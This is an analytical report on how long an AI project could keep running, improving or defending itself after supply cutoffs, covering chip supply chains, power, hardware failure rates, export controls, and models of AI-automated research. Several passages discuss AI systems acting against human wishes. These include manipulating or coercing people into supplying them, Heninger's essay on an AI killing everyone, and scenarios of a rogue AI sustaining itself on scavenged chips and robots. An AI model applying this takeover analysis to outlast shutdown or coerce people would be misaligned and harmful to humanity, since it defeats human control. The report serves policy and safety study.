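# Separate thresholds for an AI project's survival, continued growth and military defensibility

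## What an AI project runs on and three ways it can depend on outsiders

An AI project is any effort to train and run advanced AI systems. It may be a company, a state programme, or a group of AI systems acting against human wishes. Every project needs chips, electricity, spare parts, skilled people and physical security, and outsiders supply much of this. Anyone who hopes to restrain a project by cutting off its supplies, or to protect one from a cutoff, has to know what it could still do on its own.

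If a company's chip deliveries stop, whether it can keep running, whether its AI can keep improving and whether someone can close it by force are separate questions that can have different answers. The chips already in its data centres keep working, and its researchers can keep looking for better ways to train models on them. But if the company rents those chips from the firm that stopped the deliveries, it may have to shut down within the day. Even ten years' worth of spare parts would not protect its data centres from a missile attack.

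### The supply chain

AI systems run in data centres, which contain processors, memory, networking equipment, cooling systems and backup power (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). The processors are AI chips, built for the enormous number of multiplications that a neural network requires. They turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a data centre that loses its cooling soon has to switch them off. Technicians need a store of spare parts to replace the servers, cables and pumps that fail.

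Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips but does not manufacture them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the largest supplier's share of the market at about 86 per cent. To make a chip, a factory first prints the processor, called the logic die, on a silicon wafer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) accounts for about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced production, according to the research group Epoch AI. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory, and TSMC also does about 90 per cent of that, according to Akimitsu.

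Only three firms make HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Their ranking can change within months. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reported that Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) put SK hynix's share at 50 per cent, down from 58 a quarter earlier, and cited an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook it in the third quarter.

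The step in chip production that limits output also changes. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies, so packaging and memory were the scarce steps that year. By mid-2026 logic dies were in short supply too. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that demand for AI processors had filled the relevant production lines at TSMC, which it says took 72.5 per cent of all contract chipmaking revenue.

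To print advanced dies, a factory needs lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto the wafer. The leading generations require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The myth of AI sovereignty* puts their price at roughly $380 million each and calls two of ASML's suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, irreplaceable. China is trying to build an alternative. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Shanghai company has begun mass-producing an older type of machine, with deliveries to Chinese chipmakers planned for 2026. China has also announced progress on EUV, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, judged in October that it was still far behind ASML.

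Further back in the supply chain, single countries dominate. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu uses the case to explain why the danger at such points comes almost entirely from a refusal to sell rather than from a higher price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in its price raises that cost by about θ per cent. Doubling the price of an input that accounts for a thousandth of the cost therefore adds a tenth of one per cent, but without the input nobody can make the product.

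Electricity is less concentrated, and the difficulty is getting connected to the grid. Marciniak points out that a country can have enough power while one region lacks the lines and substations to deliver it. In the United States, a new power plant typically waits about five years to join the grid. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match the maximum power they are allowed to draw from the grid. Such a data centre depends less on the grid, but if its generators burn gas, it depends on its gas supplier.

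Akimitsu's table of the supply chain does not include cooling equipment, spare parts or maintenance staff, which a data centre would need long before it needed a new lithography machine. The best figures on concentration therefore cover the making of new chips, and are more relevant to whether a project can expand than to whether it can keep running.

### Stock and flow

A supply cutoff is a deliberate refusal by outsiders to provide an input such as chips, machine servicing, fuel or electricity. How quickly it takes effect depends on what the project already holds (its stock, such as installed chips) and what must keep arriving (the flow, such as electricity). After a cutoff, a stored input lasts for the amount stored divided by the rate of use, so a site that burns 50 tonnes of fuel a day and has 500 tonnes in its tanks has enough for ten days.

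Cutting off new supplies reduces an existing stock only slowly, as OpenAI's computing power illustrates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company had computing power equal to about 400,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year later. Over the same year, the electrical capacity of its data centres grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If all additions had stopped at the end of 2024 but existing contracts and power supplies had continued, OpenAI would have kept the computing power it already had, less whatever broke. It could have gone on serving users and training models, but it would have finished 2025 with less than a quarter of the computing power it actually had.

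Even new chips keep arriving for a while if the company that refuses to supply a project is early in the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. If TSMC stopped making dies for a project today, chips already past that stage could keep arriving for nearly four months, whereas a customs service could stop them at the port the same day. If ASML refused to sell new lithography machines, the effect on chip supply would take even longer, because existing factories would keep producing.

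ASML could also stop servicing the machines it has already sold. Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought in €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025. That figure doesn't separate maintenance from upgrades or show how long a machine would run without service. Still, a chip factory that owns its equipment continues to need the company that built it.

When an AI project rents its chips, they become a flow rather than a stock, because the owner can cut off access to chips that still work perfectly. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Few companies own enough chips to rent them out on the necessary scale. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing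 power at the end of 2025.

### Projects and outsiders

For a company, the nearest outsider is the government of the country where its data centres are, which can order a power company to disconnect them. Foreign states can block exports to the company. Suppliers can also decide for themselves not to supply it, and some of them are its competitors. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI.

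A state programme on its own territory does not depend on a separate host government, but it may rely heavily on a foreign one. The think tank IFP estimated that a US export rule could allow up to one million AI chips into China, which would give Chinese developers about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in a year. If Chinese buyers bought the full amount, most of their new chips would depend on a permission that Washington could withdraw.

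Several outsiders may also act as a coalition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, notes that most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers more of the industry and counts fewer than 20 factories. By either count, there are few enough for inspectors to watch. The steps that are hardest to replace also fall under only a few governments, chiefly those of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States.

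It is less certain that a refusal would hold. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the idea that American chips are a permanent chokepoint, partly because smuggling is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets. A project that can buy chips through a third country has not been cut off, even if its opponents have announced a cutoff.

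If a project is run by AI systems acting against human wishes, the technicians a company would count as its own staff are outsiders, and they could refuse to replace a failed pump. They might also help, knowingly or not. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such systems could manipulate or coerce some people into providing what they need. The same data centre, with the same staff, can therefore depend much more on outsiders when these systems run the project than when a company does.

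### The three thresholds

The three questions about the company that lost its chip deliveries correspond to three thresholds:

- A project passes the survival threshold if it can keep its existing AI systems running for a stated time after a stated supply cutoff.
- It passes the growth threshold if it can keep improving or expanding after that cutoff. Software growth means getting more capable AI from the same chips, through better algorithms, training methods and code. Physical growth means adding chips, power plants, factories and robots. A project may manage the first without the second.
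- It passes the defence threshold if a stated attacker cannot, or will not, shut its facilities by force.

A claim about survival or growth is incomplete without details of which inputs stop, who stops them and for how long. A claim about defence is incomplete without a specific attacker, because a fence can stop burglars but not an air force. The words "will not" cover an attacker who could destroy a facility but holds back for fear of the consequences.

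Whether a project is self-sufficient depends on these details, as an invented example shows. A state programme owns its chips, generates its own power from imported gas, and stores sixty days of gas and two years' supply of spare parts. Its minister calls it self-sufficient. If foreign firms stop selling it chips for a year, the claim is true of survival, because the existing systems keep running. If a neighbouring country also shuts the gas pipeline for that year, the systems stop after sixty days and the claim is false. If the neighbour reopens the pipeline after a month, the stored gas covers the gap and the claim is true again. In all these cases the programme cannot make new chips, so the claim is false for physical growth. The programme's supplies also don't determine whether the neighbour could bomb the site.

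No published work appears to set out all three thresholds together, so this report assembles the distinction from several discussions. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and machinery that could keep making copies indefinitely if every human died. She separates staying powered from improving software and from building more hardware, but does not discuss military defence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seizing AI dominance, distinguishes survival through deterrence from competitiveness, which includes guaranteed access to chips. But it is about states, and a state can survive losing all its data centres. Supply chain studies such as Akimitsu's measure how much of each input comes from a few suppliers, but not how long a particular project would last without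 them.

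## Keeping existing systems running after supplies stop

A data centre stops when any essential input runs out, so a project cut off from several of them survives only until the first runs out. Its survival time is T = min(Sᵢ/rᵢ), where Sᵢ is the stock of input i and rᵢ is its rate of use. A site with two days of diesel and chips that will last ten years can survive the loss of the grid for two days.

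A project can make its stocks last longer by doing less. If it switches off nine-tenths of its chips, its fuel lasts several times as long, though not ten times, because pumps and networking still draw power. A few racks of servers may be enough to keep one copy of a model running, but not to serve millions of customers, so anyone who claims a project can survive also has to say how much of it must keep running.

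Losing one input can also cut off another. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a report by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, warns that a grid failure can disrupt diesel deliveries. A site would then lose its fuel supply just when it started to need it.

### Power, fuel and water

Grid electricity is the most urgent input. When it fails, batteries power the site for a few minutes while a transfer switch connects it to its own generators, which usually burn stored diesel. Any of these steps can fail even at sites with normal supplies and staff. In a 2025 survey that Donnellan and colleagues report, 45 per cent of operators named power as the main cause of their most recent damaging outage. In a 2026 survey, operators who had suffered power-related outages most often blamed the battery systems (39 per cent), followed by transfer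 switches (34 per cent) and generators (28 per cent).

Some AI training sites have less protection than that. Developers built several large ones in a hurry, with designs like those of cryptocurrency mines and relatively little backup power, although newer sites seem to have more. In a power outage, a site without generators shuts down once its batteries run out.

Diesel cannot replace the grid for long because generators burn too much of it. A large generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre, so a 100-megawatt site would burn about 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 litres a day, which is about twenty tanker lorries. The 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI's data centres could draw at the end of 2025 would take nineteen times as much.

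Some operators generate their own power from gas instead of using the grid. They usually take the gas from a pipeline and store little of it, because at ordinary pressure it fills roughly a thousand times as much space as diesel with the same energy. If the supplier cuts off the gas, the generators stop unless they can burn another fuel. A nuclear plant can run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings. Solar panels need no fuel, but they need batteries to keep chips running overnight.

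Cooling is nearly as urgent as power. Even a brief interruption can force AI chips to slow down or switch off (Robb, 2026, *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*). Whether a site needs a steady supply of water depends on its design. Evaporating a litre of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a 100-megawatt site that relied on evaporation alone would use about 3.6 million litres a day. That is six times the volume of diesel it would burn, which makes the water harder to store. A closed-loop system recirculates its water and releases the heat into the air, so it needs little new water, but its fans use more electricity.

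### Parts and technicians

A site with secure power and cooling still has to deal with broken equipment. The best recent figures come from a Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a training job on about 32,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware caused 78 per cent of them. Servers of this kind usually hold eight GPUs, so the job was interrupted about nine times a day, about seven of them because of hardware. Network switches and cables caused 5.3 per cent of all interruptions, and storage drives caused 4.4 per cent.

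Some interruptions can be fixed without replacing anything. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, separates faults that require a reset, repair or replacement from those after which training can resume on the same hardware. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, but 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs. This gap makes it hard to estimate how many spare parts a project would need.

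Hardware repairs often depend on outside companies. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips whose engineers raised the longest uninterrupted run of a large job from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July, but the time to repair a server still depended mainly on when the outside servicing company could come. A project that expected a cutoff would have to stock spare parts and train its own staff to fit them.

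Electrical equipment for the building is harder to stock, because transformers are large, expensive and already in short supply worldwide. Donnellan and colleagues report long delays for generators, transformers and switchgear. Some operators have bought second-hand equipment or turned to unproven suppliers, which seems to have caused several failures.

Software already does part of the technicians' work. At Meta, automated systems detect most faulty servers and remove them from the job. Some faults are harder to detect. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and engineers needed several hours to several days to find the cause. An AI system could take over much of that diagnosis, but a person or machine would still have to replace the part.

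Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of how long servers would last without repairs. If every hardware interruption put a server permanently out of use, 1.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day would disable half the servers in about 13 months. This overstates the losses from server faults, since restarting would bring many servers back. But it leaves out failures in the power or cooling equipment, where a single fault can stop every server at once. Half of the operators in the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey had suffered an outage that affected their business in the previous three years, even with technicians on hand. Technicians can also cause outages, and 92 per cent of respondents in the 2026 survey said that human error had contributed to their significant outages.

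### How fast a fleet of chips shrinks

If a project starts with N chips and a fraction d of the working chips fail each year without replacement, N(1−d)^t still work after t years. Half will have failed after ln(½)/ln(1−d) years, which is about 7.4 years at an illustrative failure rate of 9 per cent.

In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov extrapolated the 9 per cent annual failure rate from Meta's training of Llama 3, during which faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. He put the loss over three years at about 27 per cent. With compounding it is 25 per cent, because each year's failures come out of a smaller fleet. The main weakness of the estimate is that it counts every interruption as a dead chip.

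The newer Meta figures, treated in the same way, give a lower rate. Servers averaged 0.84 interruptions a year, or 0.105 per GPU. Faults in the GPUs, mostly in their memory, caused 32 per cent of these, which gives a failure rate of 3.3 per cent a year. Faults in devices on the PCIe links, which connect the components inside a server, caused another 18 per cent, some involving GPUs and others storage drives. Counting every fault in both groups as a dead chip raises the rate to 5.2 per cent.

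| Assumption | Yearly loss | Left after 5 years | Time until half remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 job; every GPU fault kills a chip | 9% | 62% | 7.4 years |
| Newer Meta job; every GPU fault kills a chip | 3.3% | 85% | 21 years |
| Newer Meta job; every PCIe fault kills a chip too | 5.2% | 77% | 13 years |
| Newer Meta job; no repairs, and every hardware fault disables a whole server | 48% | 4% | 1.1 years |

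Repairs explain the large difference between the last row and the others. A faulty cable or drive can put eight working GPUs out of use until a technician replaces it or moves the GPUs to another server. A project with technicians and parts loses its chips over a decade or two, but a project without them could lose most of its servers in a few years while nearly all the chips inside still worked.

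The 3.3 per cent is too high if many of the chips worked again after a restart, and too low if Meta removed many misbehaving GPUs before they interrupted the job, since the count would miss them. The rate may also rise as chips age, which makes the 21 years a weak extrapolation. Newer chips may behave differently too. *Leto* cites a study in which Nvidia's H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100.

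Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* draws on longer-term evidence from a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Cold air entered its cabinets from below, so the lowest GPUs ran coolest. In the bottom section, over 95 per cent survived for three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent of the GPUs in the coolest positions still worked, compared with a little over 60 per cent in the warmest. The six-year figures correspond to annual losses of under 2 per cent in the coolest positions and about 8 per cent in the warmest. A project that could not replace its chips would therefore have good reason to run them cooler.

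Goedecke also traces the common claim that AI chips last three years at most to an anonymous Google employee, whom an anonymous investor quoted on social media. He counters with a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server, and with Google's report of eight-year-old chips in constant use. Both companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable, but their statements are at least public and specific.

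Accountants use a different lifetime when they depreciate a server. They spread its cost over the years the owner expects to use it, and the owner can change that estimate even if the hardware stays the same. Amazon raised its estimate from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025).

Companies also stop using chips for their most demanding work long before the chips fail. Epoch AI found that recent designs were used to train leading models for a median of 3.9 years after their release. Experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimated 18 months to three years of training use, followed by several years of lighter work. Companies usually make the change because better chips are on sale. Goedecke gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly does five times the work of an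 A100 for twice the electricity, so an operator short of power gains by replacing working A100s. After a chip cutoff, the operator could not buy B100s and would keep using its A100s.

A shrinking fleet of chips can still do more useful work each year if software improves fast enough. If the fleet loses a fraction d of its chips each year and software improvements raise output per chip by a fraction g, total output after t years is proportional to [(1−d)(1+g)]^t. Output holds steady when g = d/(1−d), so offsetting an annual loss of 9 per cent requires a gain of 9.9 per cent a year, and offsetting a loss of 3.3 per cent requires 3.4 per cent.

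Meta achieved such a gain when training on 100,000 GPUs together. Something failed every 18 minutes, and restarting took 10 of those minutes, so the system did useful work only 44 per cent of the time. Salpekar and colleagues changed the software so that most of the GPUs could continue while the affected group restarted, which raised the share to 80 per cent. The same chips could then do 1.8 times as much training, enough to offset about six years of losses at 9 per cent a year. This gain can be made only once, and only on very large training jobs. The room for further efficiency gains matters more for growth than for survival.

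### Losing every human at once

Jeffrey Heninger discusses a much more severe loss of supplies in an essay for AI Impacts, a research group. Here the project is an AI acting against human wishes. Heninger responds to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. Heninger argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also doom itself.

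He argues that the AI would depend on people for electricity and chips. People run the power plants and make the parts that keep them going. The chips wear out after about five to seven years, and replacing them requires a worldwide supply chain. Much of that chain depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that engineers carry in their heads and pass on through apprenticeship. Other organisations have found these skills hard to copy even with help from living experts.

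Heninger answers four objections:

- The AI might work out how to do everything itself. He replies that it could not be confident of this without trying, and would be gambling its future on untested skills.
- It might practise first. People would find that much easier to notice than deception, because making chips or running a power grid is hard to hide.
- It might persuade or enslave the people who have the skills. It would then need the cooperation of a large group scattered across many countries, which is harder to get than that of a few chosen people.
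- It might not care whether it survives. Heninger accepts that his argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. He adds that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power and kill everyone, although he does not rule out a murder-suicide.

The main counterargument, made in a reader's comment below the essay, is that Heninger overstates the difficulties because he never tries to solve them from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial workarounds. The commenter thinks an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many more.

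Participants in online discussions have described a scenario in which an AI runs on a single chip with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from abandoned buildings, repair each other and build more robots from scrap. The AI does not need to make a new chip for decades because it can use all the existing ones. A sceptic objected that the power grid would collapse within days, but conceded that slow rebuilding was possible if the solar panels worked without the grid.

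The figures on chip failures weaken the second part of Heninger's argument. After seven years, about half of the chips would still work at a loss of 9 per cent a year, and about four-fifths at 3.3 per cent. Those rates assume that someone keeps repairing the servers, and without repairs most servers could fail within a few years. Even then, a few per cent of the world's chips would be plenty for an AI that needed only a few racks. His case therefore depends mostly on electricity and repairs, and on whether the AI has enough capable robots before the people disappear. How many human workers an AI-run industry would still need is a separate question about physical growth.

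Heninger's scenario is also far harsher than a chip embargo, which stops only the supply of new chips. Under an embargo, a company that owns its chips could lose a few per cent of them a year and otherwise carry on, because power companies would still sell it electricity, technicians would still come to work, and the factory that makes replacement pumps would stay open. If everyone died, almost every input would stop on the same day, and the AI would survive only as long as its power lasted. An AI that couldn't outlive humanity could therefore still run for many years under an embargo.

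### Hardware that outsiders can revoke

The decay calculation assumes that a project can keep using its chips until they break. If an outsider can withdraw the chips, the project's survival time is at most the notice the outsider gives.

An AI project that rents its chips may be able to keep running for only a short time after supplies stop. Since 19 November 2026, a new US rule has required foreign data centres to have a licence to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. If the licence does not come, a Chinese company renting chips in such a data centre will lose the capacity above the limit after those 90 days, even though the chips might work for another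 ten years.

A project that owns its chips and keeps them on its own premises could still lose the use of them if the manufacturer can switch them off remotely. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips have any such mechanism and argues that they should not have one, because hackers could exploit it. It cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. NVIDIA would lose foreign customers if they believed its chips had a kill switch, so its denial is weaker evidence than an independent inspection would be.

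Nvidia offers tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, that reports the condition and location of GPUs to their owners. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025) described it as optional and unable to change how a chip behaves. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that buy GPUs to rent them out) outside the United States. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 GPUs already run it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A government can use tracking to find roughly where smuggled chips are, but to stop them it still has to persuade or force someone nearby to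 disconnect them, which is difficult if the chips belong to a hostile state programme.

Suppliers can also withhold updates. During the newer Meta job, a bug in the built-in software of some storage drives stopped servers from writing data to them. Meta could remove the affected servers, but the drive's manufacturer normally fixes such bugs. Without the manufacturer's help, a project would have to write its own fix or use up its spare drives. Withholding updates has no effect until a fault appears, so the harm comes slowly and unpredictably.

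The US Congress is considering three bills that would tighten these controls. None was law as of 4 December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but their sponsors had secured agreement to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of checking whether exported AI chips had been diverted. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes a March version that gives the department up to a year and lets it choose between methods such as inspections and location signals. Under that version, the mechanism has to verify where a chip is but does not have to disable it. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a company could remove incriminating items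 before the inspectors arrived. The industry's trade association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

The MATCH Act would require ASML and similar companies to get American permission to service restricted chipmaking machines in China. An earlier draft would have banned this servicing outright. A refusal could slow a Chinese chip factory and so reduce the supply of replacement chips, but it would not affect chips already in a data centre.

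The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. At yearly loss rates of 3.3 to 9 per cent, a project that owned its chips and received no replacements would lose between 5 and 13 per cent of them over that time. The bill also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres, and they could lose access to all of those chips at once.

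## Improving AI on a fixed stock of chips

A project cut off from new chips still has its old ones, minus the few per cent that fail each year. Its AI can keep improving if better software can substitute for new chips. In that case, a project that owns its chips passes the software version of the growth threshold, and an embargo limits only its physical growth.

Software here includes algorithms, code, training data and the tools around the model. Researchers usually measure software progress by efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a newer system needs to match an older one. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that efficiency was doubling about every six months.

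Most such estimates come from years when computing power was also growing fast. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, instead compared methods at a fixed budget. They trained small models using different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or one doubling every 13 months. However, leading systems in early 2025 used about ten million times as much computing power as these models, and the people who invented the recipes had more chips to experiment with each year.

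### When AI does the research

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Suppose these AIs find a way to run on half the computing power. The same chips can then run twice as many of them, and they do twice as much research. But they will have made the easiest discoveries first, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more work. If it takes less than twice as much work, it arrives sooner than the last one and progress speeds up, but if it takes more, progress slows down.

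In Eth and Davidson's analysis, whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Doubling software once more requires multiplying total research by 2^(1/r). Since each doubling of software also doubles the workforce, the next doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

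In their worked runs, the first doubling takes a month, a figure they chose for illustration. The same formula gives the middle column.

| Doubling of software | Days if r = 0.7 | Days if r = 1 | Days if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| 3 | 55 | 30 | 12 |
| 4 | 74 | 30 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 30 | 4.8 |
| Total | 300 | 150 | 73 |

At r = 3, the doubling times add up to about 81 days, however many doublings follow. Taken literally, that means infinite progress in under three months, so r would have to fall at some point. At r = 0.7, progress slows from the start, but software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware together. A project can pass the growth threshold without an intelligence explosion, because it only has to keep improving.

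To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of algorithm ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. Eth and Davidson thought each omission might double r, which gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical figures come from a period when hardware was also growing. Both adjustments are judgements. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that AI could do all the research, the stock of chips stayed fixed from then on, and nobody intervened.

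The reduced range for r still covers very different rates of improvement. If the first doubling again takes a month, an r of 0.5 gives between three and four doublings in the first year, while an r of 2 gives ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, in a little over three months.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used later estimates of r, which averaged between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the 90 per cent range extended below 1. Using the central estimates and assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months, they calculated that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. They warn that r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips than these estimates suggest. Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent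 check on his earlier work.

A large AI workforce would not need new chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, which Chan and colleagues widen to a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research instead of serving customers.

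### Whether experiments would run short

Twenty million researchers still have to test their ideas, and tests of new training methods need chips. If every useful idea requires a large experiment, most of the new researchers will be waiting for computing time.

How far AI can improve on a fixed stock of chips depends on how easily research work can replace computing power. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, where extra drivers can't move more goods without extra lorries. When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power caps research output, however many researchers there are. When σ is above 1, enough extra research work can make up for a lack of computing power.

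Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, built this into a model of software progress:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is software quality, K is the computing power used for research, and L is the amount of research work, including work by AI. F combines K and L according to σ, θ sets the overall speed, and λ accounts for the inefficiency of many researchers working in parallel. φ describes whether proportional improvements get easier to find (above 1) or harder (below 1) as software gets better.

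When σ is above 1, software progress on fixed chips can explode if φ + λ is greater than 1. When σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, so software progress can explode only if φ itself is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

The estimate of σ is based on how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from people to chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

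Measuring computing power directly gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which means that researchers and chips replace each other easily. Counting instead how many experiments near the size of the largest models each company could run gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are of no use without more experiments.

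The results differ because the price of computing fell while the largest models grew. Relative to the cost of a researcher, a unit of computing became cheaper but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If the input is raw computing, that looks like a switch to the cheaper input, but if it is large experiments, the companies seem to have been forced to pay more for something they needed.

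The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had a single press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending, in which the company spent a third as much on research computing as on training. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They say this could make the experiment-based estimate badly wrong.

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways AI researchers might use less computing power. Researchers could catch bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, or work on prompts and tools that need little training. They could also test ideas on small models to predict how large ones would behave. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

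The GPT-4 example is weaker evidence than it looks. Whitfill and Wu allow for such predictions in their model and find that a fixed ability to extrapolate, even from experiments a thousandth of the size, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. Those conditions would change only if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating.

More efficient software doesn't automatically solve the problem either. If a new method halves the computing needed for training, a company can run twice as many experiments of the old size. But it can also train a model that would previously have taken twice the computing, and it may then need larger experiments to learn anything useful about that model. Chan and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow with the models.

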